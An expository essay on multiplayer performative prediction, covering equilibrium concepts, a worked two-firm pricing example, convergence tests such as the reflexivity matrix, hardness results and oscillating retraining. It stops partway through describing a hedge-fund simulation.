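# When several deployed learning systems change the data they all train on

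## How to describe learners that change one another's data

A machine-learning model is a rule for making predictions or decisions, with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training a model means choosing parameters that do well on past data. Many systems in everyday use help produce the data they are later trained on, which violates the standard theory's assumption that future data will come from the same source, in the same proportions, whatever the model does. People watch much of what a video service recommends, and the service then trains its recommender on what they watched. A shop's pricing software learns from sales that its earlier prices encouraged or discouraged. When engineers retrain the model on the new data and deploy the result, the data changes again.

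Several such systems often act on the same people. Drivers in one city use different navigation apps, and travellers compare fares before they book. A change in one company's model therefore alters the data that other companies train on, and their retrained models alter the first company's data in turn. A natural model of this is a game in the mathematical sense, where each player's result depends on everyone's choices. The players here are learners. A learner is a deployed system together with the organisation that runs it and updates its model on data gathered after deployment. To specify the game, a modeller has to say what each learner can choose, what it tries to minimise, and how the data respond, which is where most of the room for error lies.

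### One learner

The usual starting point is the single-learner framework in *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020). Here θ denotes the model's parameters and z denotes one item of data, such as a loan applicant's finances and whether the applicant repaid. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on z. Ordinary training looks for the θ with the lowest average loss on data from one fixed distribution, which describes how often each possible z occurs. *Performative Prediction* replaces the fixed distribution with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution that results when the learner deploys θ. In the paper's banking example, a model that rates an applicant as risky leads the bank to charge more interest, which makes default more likely, so the bank's new data differ from the data the model was trained on.

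A prediction can make the predicted outcome more or less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital examples. A forecast that a discharged patient will soon return prompts follow-up care, which may prevent the return. A forecast that a patient will probably die may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts how economists argued over the same feedback between the 1920s and the 1950s. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a published forecast invalidates itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that at least one possible forecast will come true even after publication if outcomes respond to forecasts without sudden jumps.

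The distribution map is a drastic simplification. It assumes that the same model always yields the same data, whatever came before. It also combines all human behaviour into one function, so applicants who tidy up their accounts to please the bank appear only through the data they generate. In practice, nobody knows this function. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, knew of no work that had built a map by deploying many models and recording the distribution each one produced. Researchers mostly take a real, static dataset and add an assumed response mechanism.

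Given a map, repeated retraining is easy to state. The learner deploys θₜ, collects data from D(θₜ), finds the model with the lowest average loss on those data, deploys it as θₜ₊₁, and does the same again. A model is performatively stable if this procedure hands the same model back. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is the average loss of a model on the data that the model itself brings about:

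PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over z from D(θ)

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the stable model and the optimal model can differ. Each case has a feature X, equal to +1 or −1. The outcome is 1 with probability ½ + μX + εθX, and the model predicts ½ + θX. Here μ is the real link between feature and outcome, and ε is how strongly predictions shift outcomes in the same direction. With squared error as the loss, the best model without feedback has θ = μ, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

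With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, a learner that starts at θ = 0.2 and keeps retraining moves to 0.24, then 0.248, and converges to 0.25. There the model predicts 75% for cases with X = +1, and 75% of them come out as 1. The optimal θ is one third, where the model predicts 83% but only 77% come out as 1. Its average squared error is still lower, 0.183 against 0.1875, because the exaggerated prediction moves outcomes further from fifty-fifty, which makes them easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to get a low loss: learning, which is fitting the data as they stand, and steering, which is moving the data to where a good fit is easier.

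The gap can be much worse than in the coin example. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point to cases in which the stable model has the highest performative risk of all, some of them from Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025). To construct a simple case, suppose a forecaster publishes a probability p for an event, which then happens with probability 0.5 + 0.8(p − 0.5), a strong bandwagon effect. Only a forecast of 50% matches the resulting probability, and retraining moves any other forecast towards it. For example, a forecast of 90% produces a frequency of 82%, a forecast of 82% produces 75.6%, and so on. But a forecast of 50% has an average squared error of 0.25, the highest of any forecast. A forecast of 100% would make the event happen 90% of the time, with an average squared error of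 0.10.

Stability is still worth studying because retraining, if it converges, converges to a stable point, and because a learner can test for it. The learner collects data under its current model, trains the best model it can on those data, and checks whether the new model beats the current one. To test for optimality, it would need to know how every other model would have performed on the data that model would have produced, and the current data do not contain this information. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber because the data collected under the model never contradict it, even though a better model may exist.

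### How the learners' data hang together

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) gives the general form for many learners. Each learner i, out of n, chooses xᵢ, which may be the millions of parameters of a model or a single price. It has its own loss ℓᵢ, and its data zᵢ come from its own distribution Dᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ), which depends on what all the learners have deployed. Its expected loss Lᵢ is the average of ℓᵢ over that distribution. In most applications, the learners affect one another only through the data. A bank's loss depends on its own model and its own applicants, and other banks affect that loss only by changing who applies and what the applications look like. Narang and colleagues call such a game separable.

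Two assumptions are easy to overlook. First, users' reactions, however shrewd, are part of Dᵢ, so users are not players in the game. Second, each learner can see the others' choices, on the reasoning that if the public can respond to a deployed model, so can a competitor. This is reasonable for prices but less obviously so for the internals of a recommender, though in a separable game a learner that simply retrains needs only its own data.

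Within the general form, a modeller still has to decide how the learners' distributions relate. Sometimes all the learners share one distribution. For example, when several navigation apps forecast travel times on the same roads and drivers follow their recommendations, the resulting travel times are the same for every app. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, studied this shared form, using hedge funds as their motivating case. Each fund predicts a price from the same features. The price equals a baseline, minus a weighted sum of the funds' predictions, plus noise, where a fund's weight represents the capital it can use to move the market. For linear models and squared error, Piliouras and Yu proved that a set of models is stable exactly when it has the lowest possible total loss.

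That equivalence depends on the set-up, and we should not expect it elsewhere. The funds' models shift the average price but not the size of the noise, so no fund can make the price more predictable by moving it. In the coin example, the model could make the outcome more predictable, and the stable model differed from the optimal one.

Ride-hailing takes the linked form rather than the shared one. Each of two companies sees its own demand, but passengers compare fares, so each company's demand depends on both companies' prices. University admissions work the same way: applicants write with several universities in mind, and each university sees only its own applications. In the shared form, a change by one learner reaches all the others through the same data. In the linked form, each learner's effect on another's data is a separate quantity that somebody has to estimate. These effects may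 well be unequal, with a large firm changing a small one's demand far more than the reverse. Kehrenberg and colleagues also describe the limiting case in which each bank has a wholly isolated set of customers. The data then doesn't connect the learners, so studying them together is interesting only if the banks want to end up with one common model.

People may also respond to a model by switching to another service. One can describe this by holding each group's behaviour constant and letting the deployed models change the groups' shares in each learner's training data. In extreme cases, a group drops out of a learner's data.

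The last choice concerns time. What a listener plays this month depends on years of recommended playlists, to take an example from Farina and Perdomo, and a map that looks only at the current model misses this. The simplest repair, which they credit to Gavin Brown, Shlomi Hod and Iden Kalemaj, is a mixture of old and new:

Dₜ = (1 − α) Dₜ₋₁ + α D(θₜ)

With α = 0.2, a newly deployed model moves the data a fifth of the way to the distribution where they will eventually settle in one round, and about two thirds of the way in five. A learner that retrains every round is therefore fitting data that partly reflect models it has already replaced. A transition map is a more general way to describe this. It takes the current model and the last distribution and returns the next distribution. A stable point is then a model and a distribution such that the distribution no longer changes under the model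 and the model is the best fit to it.

Whether the model needs memory depends on how quickly people adjust compared with how often the learner retrains. Kehrenberg and colleagues think that traffic settles into a new pattern within hours of a change in recommended routes, while loan applicants may need years to work out what a bank rewards. The memoryless map is therefore probably good enough for a navigation company that retrains weekly, but probably not for the bank.

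### Stability, Nash equilibrium and the joint optimum

A set of deployed models x* = (x₁*, …, xₙ*) is a performatively stable equilibrium if no learner could lower its loss by switching to another model while everyone's data stayed fixed at the distributions that x* produces. In a separable game, this means that each learner's model is the best fit to that learner's own data, and each learner can check its part of the condition without information from the others.

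When the data change in response to the models, a Nash equilibrium is a set of models from which no learner can lower its own loss by changing its model while the others keep theirs, even counting the change in the data that this would cause. The joint optimum is the set of models with the lowest total loss, L₁ + … + Lₙ. Narang and colleagues call it the social optimum, which is the standard term in game theory but a little misleading here, since the sum includes only the learners' losses.

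Narang and colleagues make the relation between the first two exact by splitting a derivative. How does learner i's expected loss change when it nudges xᵢ? There are two routes:

dLᵢ/dxᵢ = Pᵢ + Qᵢ

Pᵢ is the change in learner i's loss when its model changes and the data stay fixed. Qᵢ is the change in loss due to the shift in learner i's own data when it alone moves. These two derivatives express the earlier distinction between learning and steering. At a Nash equilibrium, Pᵢ + Qᵢ = 0 for every learner. At a performatively stable equilibrium, Pᵢ = 0 for every learner, and Qᵢ can take any value. Both statements assume smooth losses and models that are not at a limit such as a price cap. The statement about stability also assumes convex (bowl-shaped) losses, for which any local minimum is a global one. For the joint optimum, one adds a third term, the effect of xᵢ on every other learner's loss,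 and sets the sum to zero.

The split also explains why retraining does not account for Qᵢ. A learner can compute Pᵢ from data it already has, but Qᵢ depends on how people would react to a model they have not yet encountered. To estimate Qᵢ, the learner has to experiment or assume a model of their reaction. A company that only retrains on fresh data follows Pᵢ. If the process converges, as it will when the data respond weakly enough to the models, it converges to a stable equilibrium.

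Narang and colleagues consider the Nash equilibrium more informative, and more natural for learners sophisticated enough to anticipate their own influence. It is also harder to find, because the full game can lack monotonicity, which general methods for finding a Nash equilibrium rely on, even when each learner's loss is well behaved on fixed data.

### Two firms that set prices

An example small enough for pencil and paper shows how the three ideas differ. It has the form of a ride-share example in Narang and colleagues, with simple numbers put in. Firm 1 sets a price x₁ and firm 2 a price x₂. Firm i's average demand is

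zᵢ = 10 − 0.6xᵢ + 0.3xⱼ

so that a firm loses 0.6 units of demand for each unit it adds to its own price and picks up 0.3 for each unit its rival adds. Its loss is

ℓᵢ = −zᵢxᵢ + xᵢ²/2

The first part of the loss is revenue with a minus sign. The second is a penalty on high prices, which can represent lost goodwill. Some such penalty is necessary because a firm that took its demand as given would otherwise keep raising its price without limit. The payoff is the loss with its sign reversed.

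When two firms only retrain, each treats its latest demand, zᵢ, as fixed and picks the best price for it. The derivative of the loss is then Pᵢ = xᵢ − zᵢ, so the best price equals the demand. If both firms start at a price of 5, they observe demand of 8.5 and raise the price to 8.5. Demand falls to 7.45, they cut the price to 7.45, and the next prices are 7.77 and 7.67. Prices settle where x = 10 − 0.3x, which gives a price of 7.69 and a payoff of 29.6 for each firm. At that price, an analyst at either firm who refits the price to the latest sales will find that it is already right.

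It is right only if demand stays fixed. But a firm that raises its price loses demand, which adds Qᵢ = 0.6xᵢ to the derivative. At the stable prices, Qᵢ is positive (4.62), so a firm would reduce its loss by cutting its price. Setting Pᵢ + Qᵢ = 0 for both firms gives 1.9x = 10, so the Nash price is 5.26 and each firm's payoff is 30.5.

The joint optimum is the pair of prices that maximizes the sum of the two payoffs. When both firms charge x, each firm's payoff is 10x − 0.8x², which peaks at 31.25 when x = 6.25. This price is above the Nash price because a firm that raises its price sends customers to the other firm, and the sum includes the other firm's gain.

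| | Price | Demand | Payoff per firm | Pᵢ (fit to present data) | Qᵢ (change in own data) | Effect on rival's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable equilibrium | 7.69 | 7.69 | 29.6 | 0 | 4.62 | −2.31 |
| Nash equilibrium | 5.26 | 8.42 | 30.5 | −3.16 | 3.16 | −1.58 |
| Joint optimum | 6.25 | 8.13 | 31.25 | −1.88 | 3.75 | −1.88 |

In the bottom row, the last three columns add up to zero, apart from rounding. At the joint optimum, either firm could raise its own payoff by undercutting the other. If one drops its price to 5.40, its payoff rises to about 32.0 and the other's falls to about 29.7. The firms therefore won't stay at the joint optimum without some agreement or outside control.

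The ranking in the table holds only if the penalty term represents a cost that the firms actually bear. On revenue alone, the stable prices are best, at 59.2 per firm, compared with 50.8 at the joint optimum and 44.3 at the Nash equilibrium.

If one firm anticipates its effect on demand and the other only retrains, their prices settle at about 5.54 and 7.29. The firm that anticipates gets a payoff of 33.8, and the one that retrains gets 26.6. If the second firm also starts to anticipate its effect, both reach the Nash equilibrium and get 30.5, so the second firm gains and the first loses. Narang and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations built on records of Uber and Lyft rides from eleven locations in Boston. When one company updated its prices as though nobody's prices affected demand, its better-informed rival earned more revenue than it would have at the Nash equilibrium.

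Firms can do worse at the Nash equilibrium than at the stable one. If both price effects in the example are changed to 0.4, every customer whom one firm loses by raising its price goes to the other. The stable price and the jointly optimal price are then both 10, with a payoff of 50 for each firm, while the Nash price is 7.14, with a payoff of 45.9. Two firms that ignore their own influence on demand unintentionally set the price a cartel would, because each treats its own demand as fixed and total demand in this market really is fixed. At the Nash equilibrium, each firm takes into account that it can win customers from the other by cutting its price, so both charge less and earn less.

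Which equilibrium serves the learners better depends on the market, and Narang and colleagues left the general comparison open. They did compare the two in the Boston simulation, using the price of anarchy, which is the ratio of the total loss at an equilibrium to the total loss at the joint optimum. Because the losses here are negative earnings, the ratio is below one, and closer to one is better. It was 0.899 at the Nash equilibrium and 0.829 at the stable equilibrium. (The first version of the two-firm example gives 0.975 and 0.947.) The simulation used a rule of thumb that a 50% rise in price cuts demand by 75%, so its figures illustrate the method better than they describe Boston.

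None of these quantities measures the customers' welfare. In the first version of the example, customers pay the least and buy the most at the Nash equilibrium, and they would pay almost a fifth more per unit at the firms' joint optimum. In the second version, they would pay 40% more at the joint optimum. To find out whether an outcome is good for the people whose behaviour makes up the data, a modeller has to define a measure of their welfare and evaluate it at each of the three points.

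## Testing whether repeated retraining will settle

A stable equilibrium matters in practice only if retraining reaches it. The two firms in the pricing example reached theirs within a few rounds, but the definition doesn't guarantee this, and with slightly different numbers their prices would have swung further apart each round. A modeller can often rule out such divergence in advance by comparing how much the data shift when the deployed models change with how sharply each learner's loss rises as its model moves away from the best fit.

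### The condition for one learner

The theorem that Perdomo and colleagues proved for a single learner uses three numbers. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data distribution moves per unit of change in the model's parameters. The distance between two distributions here is the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance one has to shift the data points to turn one distribution into the other. The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when a data point or a parameter moves by one unit. The curvature γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss bends upwards as the parameters change. A loss with γ above zero is strongly convex, a bowl with no flat stretches. Retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

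εβ/γ < 1

If the learner deploys a model that differs from the current one by one unit, the data shift by at most ε. The slope of the average loss at the old minimum, which was zero, can then be as much as εβ. Since the slope rises by at least γ per unit, the new minimum lies within εβ/γ of the old one. Retraining therefore brings any two models closer together when εβ/γ is below 1. A map with this property is called a contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, it has exactly one fixed point, and repeating the map leads there.

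In the coin example the ratio is 0.2, and the distance to the stable model fell from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002. A system can pass the test and still take many rounds to settle. A ratio of 0.5 cuts the initial distance to a thousandth in ten rounds, but 0.9 takes 66 rounds and 0.99 takes nearly 700. At 0.9, a bank that retrains every quarter would need more than sixteen years.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions is dropped. The most surprising failure comes from dropping curvature. Let the parameter θ lie between −1 and 1, let the outcome be εθ, and let the loss be the outcome times θ. For a fixed outcome, this loss is a straight line in θ, so it has no curvature. The best fit is always the end of the range with the opposite sign to the outcome, so retraining jumps between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is. A better proof cannot improve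 the theorem's guaranteed speed, because Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, constructed a problem in which the error shrinks no faster than the theorem guarantees.

### From one learner to several

Narang and colleagues extended the argument to many learners. In a separable game, give each learner i its own ratio rᵢ = εᵢβᵢ/γᵢ, where εᵢ now limits how far learner i's data move per unit of change in the whole set of models. There is exactly one performatively stable equilibrium, and retraining converges to it, if

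r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ² < 1

The proof applies the one-learner argument to each learner and then combines the results. If two sets of deployed models are a distance d apart, learner i's data differ between the two cases by at most εᵢd, so its best-fitting model differs by at most rᵢd. The distance between the two sets of retrained models is the square root of the sum of the squares of these model differences, so it is at most d times the square root of the sum above. If the sum above is below 1, retraining is again a contraction.

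Farina and Perdomo point out that this condition becomes harder to meet as more learners join. If every learner has a ratio of 0.3, the condition holds for at most eleven learners.

Many systems never fit a new model in full. They take one gradient step on the current data, deploy the result, and repeat. For exact steps of a particular length, Narang and colleagues need the combined ratio to stay below 1/(2 + √2), about 0.29. (This version of the ratio uses the lowest curvature among the learners for all of them.) The limit is this low because of the step length they chose. With a much shorter step, the same inequality allows any ratio below 1. Their theorem for steps computed from samples, the realistic case, also allows any ratio below 1 if the steps are short enough. Sampling noise then keeps the models moving within a small region around the equilibrium unless the steps keep getting shorter.

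### The reflexivity matrix

A single number for the whole system doesn't show which learners affect which others. The test in *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) uses a table of these effects, called the reflexivity matrix, Γ, with one row and one column per learner.

1. For each learner i, find γᵢ, the lowest curvature of its average loss on any data it may face.
2. For each pair of learners, including each learner paired with itself, find aᵢⱼ. This is the most that the slope of learner i's average loss can change per unit of change in learner j's model, when the change acts only through the data.
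3. Divide to get the entries of the matrix, Γᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ/γᵢ. Each entry limits how far a one-unit change in learner j's model can move learner i's best-fitting model.
4. Compute the spectral radius of Γ, which is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues and gives the long-run growth factor when one applies the matrix again and again. If it is below 1, retraining settles at a single stable equilibrium from any starting point.
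5. If it is 1 or more, the test is inconclusive, and one has to look at the signs of the influences or at the response near a particular equilibrium.

Steps 1 to 3 are easy on paper and hard in the field, since aᵢⱼ concerns models that nobody has deployed yet.

In the pricing example, the slope of firm i's loss, xᵢ − zᵢ, rises by 1 per unit of xᵢ, so the curvature is 1. Γ therefore holds the sizes of the two price effects on demand, 0.6 on the diagonal and 0.3 elsewhere. The spectral radius of this symmetric two-by-two table is the sum of the two numbers, 0.9, so the system narrowly passes. The prices in the example approached 7.69 much faster than a spectral radius of 0.9 would suggest, with the error shrinking to 0.3 of its size each round, but only because both firms started at the same price. A difference between their prices shrinks by just a tenth per round.

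The proof begins by comparing two runs of the same system from different starting points. Let dⱼ be the gap between the two versions of learner j's model. After one round, the gap for learner i is at most Γᵢ₁d₁ + … + Γᵢₙdₙ, which is entry i of the matrix Γ times the list of gaps. Applying the matrix t times bounds the gaps after t rounds, and this bound shrinks to zero if the spectral radius is below 1. To show that an equilibrium exists, Mahrous and Di Pietro use the Perron–Frobenius theorem on matrices without negative entries to choose a positive weight for each learner. When each learner's gap is divided by its weight, the largest resulting value shrinks by at least a fixed factor every round. Banach's fixed-point theorem then shows that an equilibrium exists and that retraining converges to it geometrically, with the largest weighted error falling by at least the same factor each round.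 The weights can be chosen to make this factor arbitrarily close to the spectral radius.

The theorem assumes that all learners retrain at the same time, which competing companies don't do. The weighted gap can also be used to analyze staggered retraining. When a learner retrains on up-to-date data, its own weighted gap falls below the reduced limit and the other learners' gaps don't change. Once every learner has retrained, the limit has fallen by the same factor as in the theorem.

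Errors in the ordinary sense can grow before they shrink. Suppose that each 1-unit change in a large firm's model shifts a small firm's best-fitting model by 2 units, that each 1-unit change in the small firm's model shifts the large firm's by 0.3, and that neither model affects its own firm's data. The spectral radius is √(2 × 0.3), or 0.77, which is below 1, so errors eventually shrink. But an error of 1 at the large firm first becomes an error of 2 at the small firm, then 0.6 at the large firm, then 1.2 at the small firm. Someone who saw only the first round could think the errors would keep growing. Mahrous and Di Pietro saw the same early growth in a simulation of 100 learners with very lopsided influence.

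Sampling noise also causes more error close to the threshold. A learner that fits a finite sample misses the true best fit by a little each round, and these misses accumulate. The long-run error can reach the size of one miss divided by one minus the contraction factor, which is twice the miss at a factor of 0.5 and ten times the miss at 0.9.

The matrix can show that retraining will settle when the single number cannot. Suppose nine learners form a ring, and each learner's data respond only to the model of the learner before it, with an influence of 0.5. An error halves each time it passes to the next learner, so the system settles, and the spectral radius is 0.5. The condition of Narang and colleagues combines the nine ratios of 0.5 into √(9 × 0.25) = 1.5, so it fails. Their calculation allows for a change affecting every learner in full at once, but in the ring a change directly affects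 only the next learner. For k learners with an influence of c, the spectral radius is c and the single number is c√k, so the gap widens as the ring grows.

Mahrous and Di Pietro show that, for quadratic losses and data that respond linearly, the matrix test is never stricter than the older one. The matrix test is also convenient because changing the units in which one learner's model is measured changes the single number but not the spectral radius.

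### Learners that are stable only alone

An engineering team would naturally test its own system with everyone else's held constant. This can give the wrong answer. In the pricing example, raise the effect of the rival's price from 0.3 to 0.5, so that each firm retrains according to

xᵢ ← 10 − 0.6xᵢ + 0.5xⱼ

If the rival's price stays fixed, a firm's error changes sign each round and shrinks to 0.6 of its previous size, so the price settles. If both firms retrain, the stable price is 9.09 for each, but they reach it only if they start with exactly equal prices. Suppose firm 1 charges slightly more than firm 2. It loses customers to firm 2, so in the next round it cuts its price below the stable level while firm 2 raises its own above it. Firm 2 now charges more, and the gap is 1.1 times as large. The gap grows by this factor each round, so a difference of 0.10 becomes 0.26 after ten rounds,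 1.08 after twenty-five and 11.7 after fifty.

The average of the two prices converges quickly because its error shrinks to a tenth of its previous size each round. A regulator who tracked only the average would see nothing wrong. The matrix, with 0.6 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, has a spectral radius of 1.1, which in this case is exactly the factor by which the gap grows each round.

Forecasters can also drive each other off without any rivalry. Suppose two learners each try to predict a quantity y, and their forecasts x₁ and x₂ push it up:

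y = 1 + 0.6(x₁ + x₂)

With only one forecaster, y = 1 + 0.6x, and retraining leads to 2.5, where the forecast is correct. With two forecasters that both start from zero and retrain on the latest outcome, the forecasts run 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37, and each increase is 1.2 times the one before. A stable equilibrium, where retraining would leave both forecasts unchanged, exists at −5. But if both forecasts start at −4.9, retraining moves them to −4.88 and then further away. Each forecaster could show by experiment that its own feedback is 0.6, which would be harmless if it were the only forecaster.

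In this example, the matrix has no advantage over the condition of Narang and colleagues, because both give 1.2. When all learners share the same data and influence it equally, each new learner adds its full influence to the total, and the matrix can't improve on that sum. The matrix helps more as the influences become more uneven or sparse.

### When a system fails the test

A system can fail the test and still be stable. Γ records only the largest possible size of each influence, so the test treats all influences as if they reinforced one another. Suppose learner 1's best-fitting model moves by +0.6 per unit of its own model and +0.6 per unit of learner 2's, while learner 2's moves by −0.6 per unit of learner 1's and +0.6 per unit of its own. Every entry of Γ is then 0.6 and its spectral radius is 1.2, so the system fails the test. With the signs kept, the eigenvalues are 0.6 ± 0.6i, which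 have an absolute value of about 0.85. The models therefore spiral into the equilibrium, and the error shrinks by about 15% every round.

When the response is linear and nothing limits the models' range, the signed eigenvalues determine whether repeated retraining will settle. When the response is curved, they determine this only near a given equilibrium. The entries of Γ can also overstate the risk of instability because they cover every model a learner could deploy, including many that it never would. Mahrous and Di Pietro write that failing the test "alone does not diagnose instability".

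Still, a test based on Γ alone could not safely use a higher threshold. If a table of influences has no negative entries and a spectral radius above 1, the linear system with exactly those influences diverges from almost every starting point. The two forecasters are an example of such a system.

Mahrous and Di Pietro's more ambitious argument applies to every learning method, not only to retraining. For any e between 0 and 1, they construct a system with a spectral radius of 1 + e in which a hidden coin toss shifts everyone's data slightly one way or the other. The distance between the equilibria for the two cases is proportional to 1/e, and the noise is so heavy that for about 1/e rounds nobody can reliably tell which case holds. During that time, the learners' expected loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whatever method they use and even if they pool their observations.

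This is weaker evidence for the threshold than it looks. The result covers one constructed family and a limited number of rounds, as the paper acknowledges. The proof also does not depend on the spectral radius being above 1. With the same noise, the same steps lead to the same loss when the spectral radius is 1 − e or when there is no feedback, so the learners do badly because the data are noisy. The contrasting guarantee below the threshold, that total excess loss stays bounded forever, assumes that learners find the exact best fit with no sampling noise.

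A different procedure might find a stable equilibrium for the learners to deploy even where retraining moves away from it, but probably not quickly in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding one is PPAD-complete in general as soon as the ratio εβ/γ is slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution certainly exists but may be very hard to find. The standard example is a huge collection of paths in which one can look up only the neighbours of one point at a time. A path with one end must have another, but following the path to it may take an astronomical number of steps, and no known shortcut always works. A PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any in the class. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game is also PPAD-complete, and most computer scientists doubt that a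 fast method exists for such problems.

The proof takes any hard problem that asks for a point x with T(x) = x and has the data respond to a deployed model x with the value (1 − λ)x + λT(x). With squared error as the loss, the best-fitting model is this value, so a model is stable exactly when T(x) = x. A small λ makes the data follow the model almost one for one, with a sensitivity barely above 1, but finding the stable model precisely enough would still solve the hard problem. The closer the ratio is to 1, the more precision this takes. For a required accuracy of 0.001, the problem is already hard at a ratio of about 1.07, even with squared error and a linear response. Anagnostides and colleagues have a fast algorithm only when the excess over 1 is far smaller than the required accuracy.

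They also prove a limit that does not depend on any conjecture about PPAD. If a method can learn about the response only by deploying a model and seeing which model retraining returns, the number of trials it needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Their theorems concern one learner, but the linear example also works with many. Its squared error splits into a separate term for each parameter, and each parameter has its own fixed range, so each parameter can be assigned to a different learner.

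These are worst cases, and many systems above the threshold are easy to solve. Anyone who knows how y responds can find the two forecasters' equilibrium at −5 with one line of algebra. The hardness result rules out a general method that works quickly for every system that fails the test. Farina and Perdomo showed that learners can avoid this difficulty by choosing at random among several models. Learners that keep retraining may end up in cycles or chaos.

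### Where real models break the assumptions

Both tests require curvature, which common losses may lack. Farina and Perdomo note that squared error and log loss (the usual loss for predicting yes-or-no outcomes) are not strongly convex at each single data point. For example, one loan application cannot determine the weights on twenty features. Perdomo and colleagues require strong convexity at every point, so their theorem does not cover these losses unless the learner adds a penalty on large parameters. The tests for several learners require only that the average loss over the data be strongly convex. For squared error, this holds if the features vary enough to separate their effects.

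Neural networks also violate the assumption, because their loss is not even convex in the parameters. One alternative is to work with the predictions, since squared error is strongly convex in the prediction for any network. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) uses this to prove that retraining converges to a model with unique predictions. If the functions the network can represent do not form a convex set, the paper proves only that retraining ends up close to a stable model.

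This theorem requires a stronger assumption about how people respond to a new model. It measures the distance between distributions by the χ² divergence, which becomes infinite if a new model leads people to produce data that were impossible before, even if the new data lie very near the old. Under a variant of these assumptions, Khorsandi and colleagues show that retraining on the average of the last two datasets can raise the threshold from 1 to about 1.155, so the threshold depends on the retraining procedure as well as the data.

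Li and Wai (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss*, do not assume convexity and study a learner that takes noisy downhill steps. They show only that the learner gets near a model at which the loss on the data that model produces has zero slope. How near it gets depends on the noise and on how sensitive the data are to the model. A different model may fit the same data better. All these results for non-convex losses concern a single learner.

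The other doubtful assumption is that outcomes respond smoothly to predictions. Schools in Wisconsin predict which pupils are at risk of not graduating, and pupils below a cut-off qualify for extra help. Farina and Perdomo cite evidence that the chance of graduating jumps at the cut-off, so a tiny change in a pupil's score can make a large difference to the outcome. In the extreme case, no single forecast is stable. If an event happens whenever its forecast is below one half and not otherwise, retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1.

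The data can change gradually even when the change for each person is abrupt. If pupils' scores are spread evenly around the cut-off, a small change in the model moves only a few of them across it. The data can change abruptly when many cases share nearly the same score or when one decision applies to everybody.

Even where the assumptions hold, ε and β are hard to estimate without knowing the distribution map. Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, replace them with one quantity for each learner, which measures how much the change in data alters the slope of its loss per unit of change in the deployed models. A learner can calculate this from two successive datasets. Retraining converges if the curvature exceeds the square root of the sum of the squares of these quantities. With finite samples,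 the proof requires the curvature to exceed twice that root. Their algorithm uses the largest value seen so far for each learner and adds a penalty on large parameters until the curvature is 2.1 times the resulting root. In a simulated contest between two forecasting platforms, the combined error settled below 0.03 within five rounds, compared with 0.10 to 0.12 for plain retraining.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It still requires the new quantity to be finite, which excludes a response with a real jump, and it keeps the curvature assumption. The guarantee also needs an upper limit that holds for every set of models in the region that retraining passes through, but the algorithm measures only the pairs it has deployed. The largest value measured so far may be too low, in which case the test will wrongly show that the condition is met. The penalty also pulls every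 model towards zero, so the learners generally reach a different equilibrium than they would have without it.

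## What happens when retraining does not settle

Some systems have no stable model for retraining to reach. In the alternating forecast from the previous section, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is above one half and 1 otherwise. Congestion forecasts could work like this if a warning keeps enough drivers at home. A forecaster that retrains on the latest outcome publishes 0, 1, 0, 1 forever, with the maximum squared error of 1 each time. Perdomo and colleagues used this example to show that retraining can fail when the outcome changes abruptly with the forecast. The forecaster would do best to publish exactly one half every time, for a loss of 0.25 a round. But the outcome would then always be 1, so retraining would move the forecast to 1.

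Cycles can also arise when the response is smooth and a stable model exists, because the learners all correct the same error at once and so keep overshooting the stable model.

### From a stable model to chaos

Piliouras and Yu worked out what this overshooting leads to in their model of hedge funds that predict one price. Fund i's model θⁱ is a list of weights, one for each feature, which are never negative and sum to 1. Its prediction is the weighted sum of the features x. The outcome is

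y = θ₀·x − (λ₁θ¹ + … + λₙθⁿ)·x + noise

where θ₀·x is the price without the funds and λᵢ is how strongly fund i's predictions push the price down. The sum of the λᵢ is the total influence, L.

In each round, the funds update their weights by exponentiated gradient rather than refitting their models in full. A fund computes the slope of its loss on the current data with respect to each weight. It multiplies the weight by exp(−η × slope), where η is the learning rate, then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. Like a learner that only retrains, the fund ignores its own effect on the price.

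With two features, a model is a single number p, the weight on the first feature. If all the funds start with the same model and use the same learning rate, they stay identical, and one equation describes the whole system:

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ / (pₜ + (1 − pₜ) exp(u(pₜ − v)))

Here v is the stable model, and u is 2η(1 + L) times the average squared difference between the two features. The equation is simpler in terms of the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which fall by u(pₜ − v) each round. A weight above v therefore falls and a weight below v rises, and u scales the correction.

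Piliouras and Yu simulated this equation for 100 rounds from p = 0.2. Their features have variances of 3 and 7, which gives v = 0.7 and u = 20η(1 + L).

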